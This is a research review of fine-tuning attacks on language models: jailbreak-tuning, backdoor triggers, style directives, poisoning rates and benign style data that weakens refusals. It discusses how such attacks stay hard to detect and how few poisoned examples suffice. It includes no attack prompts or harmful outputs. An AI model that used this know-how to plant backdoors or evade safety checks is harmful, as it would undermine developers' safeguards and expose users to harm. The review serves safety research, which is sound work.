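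Some answers were probably never scored. With 60 requests and one answer to each, every refusal rate should be a multiple of 1/60, but none is. Each rate instead matches a whole number of refusals out of 48 to 58 answers. For example, the raw model's 94.8% is 55 out of 58, and the 67.9% for the model with the year sentence is 36 out of 53. Even if the raw model had complied in both of its missing answers and the model with the year sentence had refused in all seven of its own, the effect would remain, with refusal rates of 91.7% and 71.7%, 20 points apart.

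The drop from 94.8% to 67.9% is 27 points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points because the test set is small. The year sentence very likely reduced refusals in this fine-tuned model, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Are the fine-tuned models harder to catch?

A stealthy attack requires a low H(1,0), the harmfulness of a model fine-tuned with the trigger and tested without it. Murphy and colleagues measured H(1,0) for the research-framing jailbreak prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4 with and without the prompt, at poisoning rates from 0% to 2%, and tested each version with and without it.

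| | Tested without the prompt | Tested with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the prompt | H(0,0): baseline | H(0,1): more harmful than the baseline |
| Trained with the prompt | H(1,0): little extra harm | H(1,1): most harmful |

For this prompt, the attack was both more harmful and harder to notice. A developer who tested the model with ordinary harmful requests would see little sign of the change, while an attacker who used the prompt would get more harmful answers than raw harmful fine-tuning could produce. None of the three invented attacks in the first section had both properties.

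GPT-4 learned to comply mainly when the prompt was present, even though the training sets contained no refusals. They contained only passages from books and harmful examples with the prompt. The training set in the 2023 backdoor experiment by Qi and colleagues did include refusals.

The top row of the table shows that part of the gain came from using the prompt at test time. Fine-tuning on raw harmful examples weakened GPT-4's refusals, and using the prompt at test time weakened them further. Training with the prompt as well added more harm. On a version of GPT-4 trained only on benign data, the prompt raised the score by just 0.01 after three passes. With harmful examples in the training set, the full gain from training and testing with the prompt was between 0.32 and 0.51 after three passes, depending on the poisoning rate.

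Murphy and colleagues did not run this four-way comparison for triggers or style directives, which leaves two questions open. The first is whether triggers make the attack harder to notice. A model fine-tuned with random words might refuse harmful requests when those words are absent, as GPT-4 did without the research-framing prompt, or it might comply anyway, as in invented attack B. The published scores fit either possibility.

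The second gap concerns the source of the gain. Random words contain no instructions, so adding them only at test time should make little difference to a model that has never seen them. This is less safe to assume for style directives. An appendix to the paper compares scores for each phrase before and after fine-tuning, and the researchers describe their style directives as phrases that do not work as jailbreaks alone. But a phrase that has no effect on an untuned model may still make outputs more harmful once harmful fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The research-framing prompt had almost no effect on the version of GPT-4 with benign training, but it clearly raised the harm after raw harmful fine-tuning.

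An attack can also be hard to notice at an earlier stage, when a provider inspects the training data. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues designed two attacks that used a cipher to hide the harmful examples from this inspection. Murphy and colleagues compared these attacks with jailbreak-tuning GPT-4 using the research-framing prompt. On a different set of harmful requests, the jailbreak-tuned model was significantly more harmful. They describe their own strongest attacks as more effective but less covert. But the comparison doesn't show that concealment itself reduces harm, because the cipher attacks also trained the model to refuse uncoded requests, and answers in cipher tend to be worse.

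### How do triggers compare with jailbreak prompts?

Jailbreak-tuning with competing-objectives prompts, not triggers or style directives, produced the most harmful models overall, with scores of 0.8 or more. Allowing for uncertainty in the ranking, it was the most harmful method on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku, and among the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In earlier work, Bowen and colleagues recorded refusal rates as low as 3.6% for GPT-4o after jailbreak-tuning.

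The same prompts were much less effective without matching training. They had only part of the effect when the researchers used them after raw harmful fine-tuning, and generally little effect on untuned models. Murphy and colleagues also tried six published jailbreak methods on untuned models, with one attempt per request. All six scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, including GPT-4o. With an innocent style directive and 100 harmful training examples, GPT-4o scored 0.7 or more.

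Prompts that worked better on untuned models also tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning, even when the researchers left out the prompts that had scored 0 on untuned models. This correlation suggests that triggers and style directives might just be very weak jailbreak prompts that fine-tuning strengthens. However, few of the prompts had much effect on untuned models, so the correlation depends on a small number of cases.

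The GPT-4 results do not fit that explanation neatly. If only the strength of the prompt mattered, the research-framing jailbreak prompt should have scored higher than the neutral-context directive. Instead, the directive scored about 0.10 higher after three, four and five passes, although with only about 50 scored answers for each, chance could account for a gap of that size.

Adding a jailbreak prompt to the training examples does not always help the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 1%, GPT-4's refusal rate was 8 to 18 percentage points lower after cipher jailbreak-tuning than after raw harmful fine-tuning, but its StrongREJECT score was also 0.02 to 0.05 lower. The average convincingness of its answers had fallen by more than two points on the five-point scale. If attack success were measured by refusals alone, the cipher attack would have ranked as more severe.

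### Did the models stay capable?

Murphy and colleagues tested whether the four OpenAI models from the main runs had kept their knowledge. They gave the models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

Jailbreak-tuning left three of the four models with MMLU scores close to those of the untuned versions. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, scored lower after every kind of fine-tuning. On all four, jailbreak-tuning preserved scores at least as well as raw harmful fine-tuning did, so the gain in harmfulness did not come with a general loss of knowledge, at least compared with raw harmful fine-tuning. The researchers left the Caesar cipher out of this test because the models applied it inconsistently, which could have caused marking errors.

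The test can't detect small losses. With 570 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error on a single score is about 3 percentage points. Ten questions per subject are also too few to reveal a loss in any one subject that matters for misuse, such as chemistry.

StrongREJECT can miss much larger losses in answer quality. In their interim report, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One attack gave a harmfulness score above 93% and a refusal rate of 1.7%, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. They highlighted a lower-scoring attack instead, after checking that it usually produced detailed answers.

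### What else changed besides the trigger?

In the main runs, the trigger was probably not the only difference between the training sets, because some of the target answers appear to have changed too. The date trigger comes with a promise of a complete answer. The paper's random-words example opens with an agreement to help, although the words contain no instruction to do so, and the example with an unrelated paragraph ends in a few stray sentences.

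Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, 100 examples with the same cooperative opening could be an efficient way to undo that training, with or without a trigger in the request. The paper describes the raw examples only as harmful requests with detailed, compliant answers, and does not say whether they had similar openings. If they did not, the cooperative opening could account for some or all of the gain.

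Researchers could separate the effect of the trigger from that of the fixed opening by fine-tuning a model on each of four training sets: one with the trigger, one with the opening, one with both and one with neither. If the model trained with only the opening scored as high for harmfulness as the model trained with both, the trigger would have added nothing to the harmfulness. Murphy and colleagues did not run this comparison.

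Adding a style directive to the requests makes some change in the target answers hard to avoid. If a request asks for an explanation that a small child could follow but the target answer is in ordinary prose, the model learns to ignore the directive. Bowen and colleagues were already editing the target answers to match the added instructions in 2024. A fair comparison would therefore be raw harmful fine-tuning on the same restyled answers, with the directive removed from the requests.

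The GPT-4 test with the year sentence is cleaner. Murphy and colleagues describe it as a simplified date trigger that only adds a sentence to the user's request. This implies that the target answers stayed the same, so the gain of 0.19 is the best available estimate of the effect of an irrelevant phrase alone. However, the result comes from one old model, with 25 harmful examples and a single phrase.

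The neutral-context directive produced the larger GPT-4 gain, but this gain is harder to interpret because the directive's wording closely follows the research-framing jailbreak prompt. Both describe the setting and the audience, specify the kind of output that audience needs, and then instruct the model on how to behave. The jailbreak prompt calls for uncensored output and a change in behaviour, while the directive calls for typical output and no change.

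This may make the directive a good control. It keeps the structure of the jailbreak prompt but removes the permission to give harmful answers, and GPT-4 became at least as harmful. If so, the permission was not essential. But the structure may itself be part of why the jailbreak prompt works, since both texts describe how the model should behave in a special context. In that case, the directive is weak evidence about ordinary requests for a formal tone or a simple explanation. The GPT-4o result is more useful here because its style directives included both of those requests, but the target answers changed there as well.

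When the researchers replaced the book passages with a different set of harmless examples, GPT-4o mini generally became more harmful, while GPT-4o and the two Gemini Flash models generally became less harmful. The size of the change varied greatly between added phrases. How much a trigger increases the severity of harmful outputs may therefore depend on the harmless examples used with it.

Nearly all of the harmful examples came from one set of questions and answers. Murphy and colleagues used a second set of harmful requests to compare their attack with the cipher attacks and found a similar pattern, but those were also single questions with single answers. They did not test models working as agents, which can take many steps to cause harm and so have many more chances to refuse.

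## When does the extra harm shrink or disappear?

The extra harm in GPT-4o and GPT-4 came from training sets in which no more than 2% of the examples were harmful. On small open-weight models, and in training sets with no benign examples, triggers and style directives have usually added little or no harm. These experiments differ from those on GPT-4o and GPT-4 in the amount of harmful data, the amount of training and the models used, and no single experiment separates the effects of all three.

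### Small models and low doses

Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50 or 100 (0.2% to 2%) were harmful. The attacks were raw harmful fine-tuning, the date trigger and two competing-objectives jailbreak prompts. At each poisoning rate, they tried five learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights) and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. That makes 100 combinations for each attack on each model, although they come from only 20 training runs. As a control, they also trained on benign data alone, which had a limited and fairly uniform effect.

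More harmful examples, higher learning rates and more training passes all tended to raise the harmfulness score. The attacks all did about equally little damage at the low end of these settings and made the models about equally harmful at the high end. They differed only in between, where the two jailbreak prompts produced the most harmful models. The date trigger and raw harmful fine-tuning came next, in an order that varied by setting.

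The trigger's severity gain was therefore positive at some settings and negative at others. A true gain of zero would produce this pattern, because chance alone would put the trigger ahead about half the time. A small gain would too, because with 60 test requests the margin of error on the difference between two attacks is probably around 0.1, which could easily hide a gain of 0.05. But a gain of 0.19, which a shortened version of this trigger produced on GPT-4, should have put the trigger ahead at most of the middle settings.

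The full trigger also came with the cooperative opening, which might explain some of the added harm on the commercial models. On the two small models, however, the trigger and the opening together did not reliably raise harmfulness more than raw harmful fine-tuning did. If a cooperative opening undoes refusals efficiently, its effect must depend on the model.

These runs included only one trigger and no style directives. On GPT-4, the neutral-context directive had increased harmfulness more than twice as much as the date trigger, so it would have been a better test of whether the effect also occurs in small models.

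### Does more harmful data close the gap?

Google's fine-tuning service accepted training sets that contained only harmful examples, so Murphy and colleagues could compare their usual 2% poisoning rate with a rate of 100%. The higher rate raised harmfulness by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers think this is because 2.0 Flash was already close to the maximum score at 2%. These figures show that some models have little room for any further increase, but they don't measure the gap between a trigger and raw harmful fine-tuning, because they compare each attack with itself at two poisoning rates.

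The paper does not report how many harmful examples the 100% sets contained. The higher scores could come from a larger number of harmful examples, the absence of benign ones, or both.

Adding harmful examples also brings diminishing returns. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 3,000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best scores from raw harmful fine-tuning rose only from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

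A trigger can still increase harm when the poisoning rate is high. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, using random words as the trigger made fine-tuning more harmful even without any benign data.

Extra training can also narrow the gap, at least for jailbreak prompts. At a 2% poisoning rate, the research-framing prompt's gain on GPT-4 fell from 0.51 after three passes to 0.24 after four and 0.27 after five. The cipher prompt's gain fell from 0.26 to almost zero. At 0.5%, the research-framing prompt's gain stayed between 0.32 and 0.39. Raw harmful fine-tuning may have caught up when it had 100 harmful examples to repeat, but not with only 25. However, the published table gives only the differences between the attacks, so the jailbreak-tuned models may instead have become less harmful.

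### Is it the number of harmful examples or their share?

For teaching a model a trigger, the number matters much more, as Souly and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They summarized the results with a formula for the attack success rate, A, where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

A = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

As β grows, 0.86^β approaches zero and A approaches 0.86, whatever the size of the training set. Two training sets give the same success rate when 0.86^β × ln n is the same for both. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3. To compensate, β has to rise by

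ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4.

According to the formula, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples if the training set were 100 times as large. The researchers found the formula with an automated search and warn that others could fit the data equally well, so it is a summary of these experiments rather than a general law. They saw a similar pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

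The learning rate and the position of the poisoned examples matter, as well as their number. Lower learning rates required more examples. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the attack success rate on Llama close to zero.

None of these results measure whether the trigger made answers more harmful, because Souly and colleagues did not train a model on the same harmful examples without it. Their training sets also included refusals, so a high success rate shows that the model learned when to comply and when to refuse. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples alone, without the trigger, might have produced more harmful answers, as it did in the 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment by Qi and colleagues. The judge also gave only a yes or no for each answer, so it could not have detected an improvement in quality.

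If severity follows the same rule, the benign examples in a poisoned training set do little to protect the model, and the large increase on Gemini 1.5 Flash came mostly from a larger number of harmful examples. But severity may not follow that rule, because benign examples contain no trigger and training on them may interfere little with a behaviour that depends on one. They could interfere more with raw harmful fine-tuning, which changes how the model answers ordinary requests. In that case, a trigger would keep benign data from diluting the harmful training, and this advantage would shrink as the poisoning rate rose. Testing this would require adding benign data to both kinds of training set while holding the number of harmful examples fixed.

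### What if every attack gets its best settings?

Hossain and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison between these attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Eight were base models, eight had been further trained to follow instructions, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Each harmful training set contained 1,350 examples and no benign data. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials and reported the best score within the limit on capability loss.

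The experiments with the trigger, the style directive and the jailbreak prompt used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The closest baseline is therefore raw harmful fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Attack | Average score across 21 models | Difference from raw LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak prompt | 0.84 | +0.03 |
| Raw harmful fine-tuning, all weights | 0.82 | +0.01 |
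| Raw harmful fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.81 | – |
| Date trigger | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| Neutral-context style directive | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Raw harmful fine-tuning in French | 0.76 | −0.05 |

The jailbreak prompt had the highest score of any attack on 14 of the 21 models, but the trigger and the style directive had no average advantage over raw harmful fine-tuning. Both came from *Jailbreak-Tuning*, and the same neutral-context directive had raised GPT-4's score by 0.43, so different wording can't explain why the gain disappeared.

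The inclusion of base models can't fully explain it either. A base model has little refusal training for a trigger to help undo, so including eight of them would lower the average gain. But if the other 13 models had each gained 0.2 and the base models nothing, the average would still have been 0.12.

The small negative differences don't show that triggers and style directives weaken an attack. Each model's score is the best of up to 40 noisy results, and the paper does not give margins of error for the differences between attacks. The researchers also applied the capability limit only after the search, so it may have affected some attacks more than others. If an attack's most harmful trials were also the ones that reduced capability the most, the limit would exclude them.

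### Faster learning or a higher limit?

A trigger could make harmful fine-tuning more potent by letting the model reach the same level of harmfulness with fewer examples, or by raising the highest level that training can reach. Only the second gain would remain with plenty of harmful data.

To see how the first kind would behave, suppose that raw harmful fine-tuning on d examples gives a score of

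f(d) = 0.85 × d² / (d² + 50²),

and that a trigger makes each harmful example count twice, so the score becomes f(2d). These are invented numbers, but they produce the S-shaped curve that one would expect when scores start near zero and level off near a maximum.

| Harmful examples | Raw score | Score with trigger | Severity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
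| 100 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 1,350 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The trigger doubles the effect of every training example, but it adds almost no severity with the smallest and largest training sets. A study that used only the largest training set would find no gain.

The jailbreak prompts roughly fit this pattern. They had a clear advantage in the middle of the range on Llama and Qwen, but only a small one in *TamperBench*, where harmful data was plentiful. The date trigger fits less well. It had no average advantage in *TamperBench*, but it also had no consistent advantage in the middle of the range, where faster learning should have been visible.

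The limit on scores explains part of the *TamperBench* result. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences, the strongest attack on each scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Raw LoRA fine-tuning had already reached 0.81 on Qwen3-8B and 0.83 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a trigger could have added less than 0.1. Even the jailbreak prompt, which greatly increased harmfulness in the commercial models, added only 0.03 on average.

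The extra harm may also shrink when attackers search for good training settings. If raw harmful fine-tuning works well at only a few learning rates, while the same training with a trigger works at many, a comparison at one setting could show a large gain from the trigger, and a comparison between the best of 40 trials could show none. Every attack in the main commercial runs used three training passes, and the paper does not describe a similar search for each attack. Murphy and colleagues also noticed that scores after raw harmful fine-tuning varied widely between models, whereas scores after jailbreak-tuning were often close together. Raw harmful fine-tuning may simply be less reliable, in which case a trigger would still help an attacker limited to one or two training runs.

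Neither a limit on scores nor a search for the best settings explains why the date trigger had no consistent advantage in the Llama and Qwen runs. Scores in the middle of the range had room to rise, and the researchers compared the attacks at each setting separately. Too little harmful data or training can't be the whole explanation either, because these runs ranged from almost no harm to nearly the maximum.

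*TamperBench* can't separate these explanations, because its main comparison had plentiful harmful data, a search for the best settings and scores near the maximum all at once. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker version of raw LoRA fine-tuning, with 2% harmful data and less training. After a search for the best settings, it scored 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and the Llama-3-8B base model, and 0.39 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Those scores left plenty of room for a trigger or style directive to raise them, but the test was designed to evaluate defences and included neither.

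### Do larger models gain more?

Murphy and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how strong the model is. Their results fit this idea, since the gains were clear on GPT-4o but inconsistent on two models with 8 billion parameters. But these models also differ in their safety training, and the fine-tuning methods may have differed too. Souly and colleagues note, when discussing GPT-3.5 Turbo, that OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

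The main evidence on model size comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the 2024 paper that introduced jailbreak-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The poisoned data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, politically biased commentary, and computer code that was safe or vulnerable depending on the year in the prompt. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%. The researchers measured what each model had learned by subtracting its score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

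Larger models generally learned more from the harmful requests. After five passes, the harmfulness score rose by 0.063 (standard error 0.020) for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher.

Gemma-2 was the exception, because its larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, which makes it look more unusual than it is. After correcting for this, they still estimated a 96% probability that the trend was reversed for the harmful requests. One possible reason is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma-2 model was unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually resistant.

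The harmful requests contained no trigger, so this trend shows how H(0,0) changes with model size, not whether triggers add more harm in larger models. If H(0,0) is higher in larger models, a trigger has less room to raise the score. The severity gain would grow with size only if H(1,1) rose faster than H(0,0).

Only the code experiment used a trigger, the year in the prompt. Larger models seemed to learn it somewhat better, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes (p = 0.13) unless the researchers left out Gemma-2. Most of the GPT models they tested separately did not learn the behaviour at all, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a 2% poisoning rate. A strong model can therefore fail to learn a trigger from this amount of poisoned data, and then the trigger can't make its answers more harmful.

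Later studies give mixed results on whether larger models are easier to poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes training data that makes a model favour a particular public figure. The attack worked for more of the figures on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model than on the 12- and 4-billion versions, so the reversed trend in Gemma-2 did not reappear in this test of Gemma-3. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks that bias a model's output on one kind of task, and reports no consistent relationship with size between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no clear trend between 1 and 4 billion, although that range is narrow.

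Poisoning during a model's initial training also gives mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned text made models prefer certain answers, and later instruction training removed more of this effect from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

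These studies measured how easily a model learns an unwanted behaviour, but none compared harmful fine-tuning with and without a trigger at different model sizes. The closest comparison comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tried raw LoRA fine-tuning and the jailbreak prompt on Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Raw LoRA | Jailbreak prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

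The gain was smaller on the larger model, because raw harmful fine-tuning scored higher while the jailbreak prompt scored about the same. This is weak evidence that model strength reduces the gain, since the researchers ran fewer trials on the larger model and both of its scores were close to the maximum. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, raw LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.93. The researchers did not test a trigger or a style directive on either of the larger models.

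## Can style instructions weaken refusals when the training data is harmless?

Yes, fine-tuning several open-weight models on harmless requests for lists or poems made them more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when those requests asked for the same style. Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, attached style directives to harmful requests in their training sets. Qi and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and warned that attackers might search for the benign datasets that weaken them most. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments on the role of style.

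### Does style wording matter before any fine-tuning?

Many requests in safety benchmarks include both a topic and a format for the answer. In the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks", "create a list of" sets the format and "healthy snacks" is the topic. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o cut 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks down to their topics, using only words already in each request. They gave both versions to 36 models that they had not fine-tuned, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

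Of the 36 models, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the original wording. The increase was largest in the Mistral models and smallest in the Gemma and Llama models, some of which refused more often when the style wording was present. The researchers found no significant link between the increase and a model's size or release date.

However, cutting the style wording often turned full requests into fragments, which made it less clear what the user wanted. In one published example, a request about testing a drug also lost the detail of which patients would receive it. Models may have answered the full requests more often partly because those requests were clearer.

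A smaller test avoids this problem by adding styles instead of removing them. Xiao and colleagues took 50 harmful topics and requested each in six styles. On average across the 36 models, the attack success rate (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.287 for archaic English, 0.134 for news stories, 0.102 for poems, 0.051 for legal documents, 0.035 for code and 0.015 for lists. With 50 topics, one extra harmful answer raises a model's rate by 0.02, so asking for a list produced less than one extra harmful answer per model on average. A large rise on list requests after fine-tuning would therefore come mostly from the fine-tuning.

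*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) reports that changing the emotional tone of harmful requests raised their success rates on 16 untuned models by up to 57 percentage points. That figure appears to count a request as answered if any of 11 tones worked, which gives the restyled requests more attempts than the originals. The average success rate for a single tone was at most 13.8%.

These results also affect how to read benchmark scores. StrongREJECT is one of the seven benchmarks, so some of its questions already contain style wording. Adding a style directive to those questions may give the model a second, conflicting instruction about form. Xiao and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results for harmful topics alone and for the same topics in a range of styles.

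### Do models comply because they attend to style words?

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Xiao and colleagues could read these weights in 35 of the 36 models. For each request, they subtracted the average attention to the topic words from the average attention to the style words. Models with a larger difference tended to have a larger rise in attack success (Spearman's rank correlation 0.456, p = 0.006).

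The correlation is weak evidence that attention to style words causes the compliance. The 35 models come from only six families. The Mistral models generally ranked high on both measures and the Gemma models low, so another difference between the families, such as their safety training, could produce much of the correlation. The correlation was also absent on two of the seven benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether attention weights can explain a model's behaviour. A better test would reduce the attention to style words in a single model and check whether the model refused more often.

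The researchers also found that, in the public instruction-tuning data for the OLMo models, style phrases that raised attack success on those models were more common than phrases that did not. A model that has seen many harmless requests in a certain style may learn to treat that style as a sign that a request is harmless. This idea led to the fine-tuning experiment.

### What happened after training on harmless lists and poems?

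Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 ordinary instructions, such as explaining the role of analytics in marketing. They wrote each instruction in six versions. One kept the original wording, one had no style wording, and four asked for a list or a poem, with that request at the start or the end. GPT-4o answered each version, and the researchers removed answers with safety-related content. All the training sets covered the same topics, so differences between the resulting models had to come from the form of the requests and answers, or from chance. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

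They then tested each model on the 2,134 harmful requests in all six forms. Let R(a,b) be the attack success rate of a model trained on style a and tested on style b, with "plain" meaning no style wording. The extra effect of matching the two styles, for lists, is

M = [R(list, list) − R(plain, list)] − [R(list, plain) − R(plain, plain)].

The first bracket measures how much more list training raises compliance with harmful list requests than plain training does. The second is the same comparison for plain harmful requests. If list training weakened refusals equally for every kind of request, M would be zero.

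Training on lists weakened refusals in general. Every kind of fine-tuning raised the attack success rate, but training on lists raised it most, even on harmful requests in other styles. Training on the original, varied wording raised it least. The rate also increased sharply when the training and test styles matched. This happened with both lists and poems, and with news stories and legal documents in a follow-up. Whether the style request came at the start or the end made little difference.

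The matching effect developed quickly. Two passes through 1,000 examples in batches of 128 take only about 16 weight updates, and the rise was becoming prominent after the first checkpoint, about three updates in.

Replacing styled examples with plain versions of the same instructions removed most of the rise in harmfulness. But the dataset stayed at 1,000 examples, so each replacement lowered both the number and the share of styled examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share when a model learned a backdoor trigger. To find out whether the same is true of harmless styles, researchers would have to add plain examples without removing styled ones.

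### Does the model learn the words or the style?

The models might have reacted to the wording of the style request instead of its meaning. To test this, Xiao and colleagues varied whether the training and test requests shared their opening words, the style they asked for, both or neither. For example, they trained a model on requests for lists and tested it on harmful requests for lists that were worded differently. They also tried requests that shared an opening verb but did not ask for the same style.

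Harmful requests for lists still raised the attack success rate significantly when they used new wording. Shared opening words without a shared style raised it much less. When training and testing used the same opening, the rise was also much larger if it asked for a list than if it was only a common verb.

A style instruction can therefore weaken refusals across more wordings than an arbitrary trigger. When Souly and colleagues trained a model to respond to three Latin-sounding words, it usually still refused when given similar phrases. After list training, a model may be less likely to refuse whenever a prompt clearly asks for a list. A developer who searched the training data for one repeated phrase could miss this problem, but could find it by testing harmful requests in a few common formats.

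The control is weaker evidence about what a meaningless trigger would do in harmless data. Its verb is common, and the model had already seen it in many contexts. A rare string of words would have been closer to a typical backdoor trigger. The verb also left the form of the answers largely open, whereas asking for lists changed both the requests and the answers. The difference between the two may therefore come partly from what the model learned to write.

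A sentence's grammatical pattern can also override its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, giving each area its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. When they replaced key words with antonyms but kept the pattern, the instruction-tuned models still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time. With random words in the same pattern, the models gave it 13% to 24% of the time. Shaib and colleagues also found that associations between sentence patterns and subjects can weaken refusals in existing models. Xiao and colleagues varied the words of the list requests but did not separately control their grammar, so a shared sentence pattern may have contributed to the effect.

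### Does the style have to be in the request?

An earlier study suggests that fine-tuning on list-formatted answers can weaken refusals even when the requests stay the same. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched benign datasets for examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal state or in the direction they would move its weights. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples chosen by internal state from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised its attack success rate from 0% to 71.0%. Their top choices were all lists or bullet points, and they then tested the format directly.

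| 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca maths questions | 56.3% |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% |

Rewriting the answers as lists raised the rate by 42.5 points, although the requests were unchanged. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the increase, since each figure is an average of five runs and the standard deviations for the two versions were 8.6 and 5.4 points. The judge, GPT-3.5, might have rated list answers as more helpful, but that alone would hardly explain such a large gap.

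He and colleagues suggest that list training makes the model start its answers with a number instead of an apology. If a model's refusals depend heavily on its first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues argue, this change could be enough to weaken them. It might also explain why list training affected harmful requests in other styles, since a model can start almost any answer with a number. A harmful request for a list would make that opening even more likely, which would produce the matching effect.

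### How large is the effect with more data?

In a larger experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless examples in a single style and tested them on harmful requests in the same style. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed the attack success rate.

| Training and test style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +0.269 | +0.280 | +0.075 |
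| Poems | +0.291 | +0.394 | +0.282 |
| News stories | +0.397 | +0.342 | +0.016 |
| Legal documents | +0.705 | +0.567 | +0.437 |
| Archaic English | −0.060 | +0.132 | +0.160 |
| Code | +0.114 | +0.360 | +0.029 |

The rate rose in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception, Qwen2.5-3B with archaic English, already answered more than half of the harmful requests in that style before fine-tuning, so its rate had less room to rise.

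These changes include both the matching effect and any general weakening of refusals. For two styles, the researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on the harmful requests in their original wording, which helps separate these effects.

| Training style | Harmful requests in the training style | Harmful requests in their original wording |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | +0.342 | +0.008 |
| Legal documents | +0.567 | +0.523 |

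The model trained on news stories became much less safe when a harmful request asked for a news story, but hardly changed otherwise. A developer who tested it with the standard benchmark questions would have seen almost no problem. Training on legal documents weakened refusals whether or not the request asked for a legal document, so most of the 0.567 rise was probably not due to the match between the requested style and the training data. The paper does not explain why the two styles differed so much.

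These success rates may also include poems on harmful topics that contain no practical detail. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores, which account for answer quality, for models fine-tuned on Dolly, another general instruction dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.30, and two larger Qwen2.5 models scored 0.20 and 0.22. Benign fine-tuning can therefore produce answers with some harmful detail, but this test did not compare styles.

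### Do newer studies find the same patterns?

Studies from 2026 confirm that benign data can weaken refusals but give a more complicated picture of which data is responsible. Cao and colleagues examined 138 fine-tuned models and found that general instruction datasets caused most of the increase in harmful compliance. They applied the same light fine-tuning method to seven chat models, with three runs for each model and dataset. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a dataset of coding instructions in 15.

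Maths word problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except on OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. He and colleagues, however, found that 100 random examples from the same maths dataset, GSM8K, raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 41.0%. The two studies used different models, amounts of data and training settings, any of which could explain the difference.

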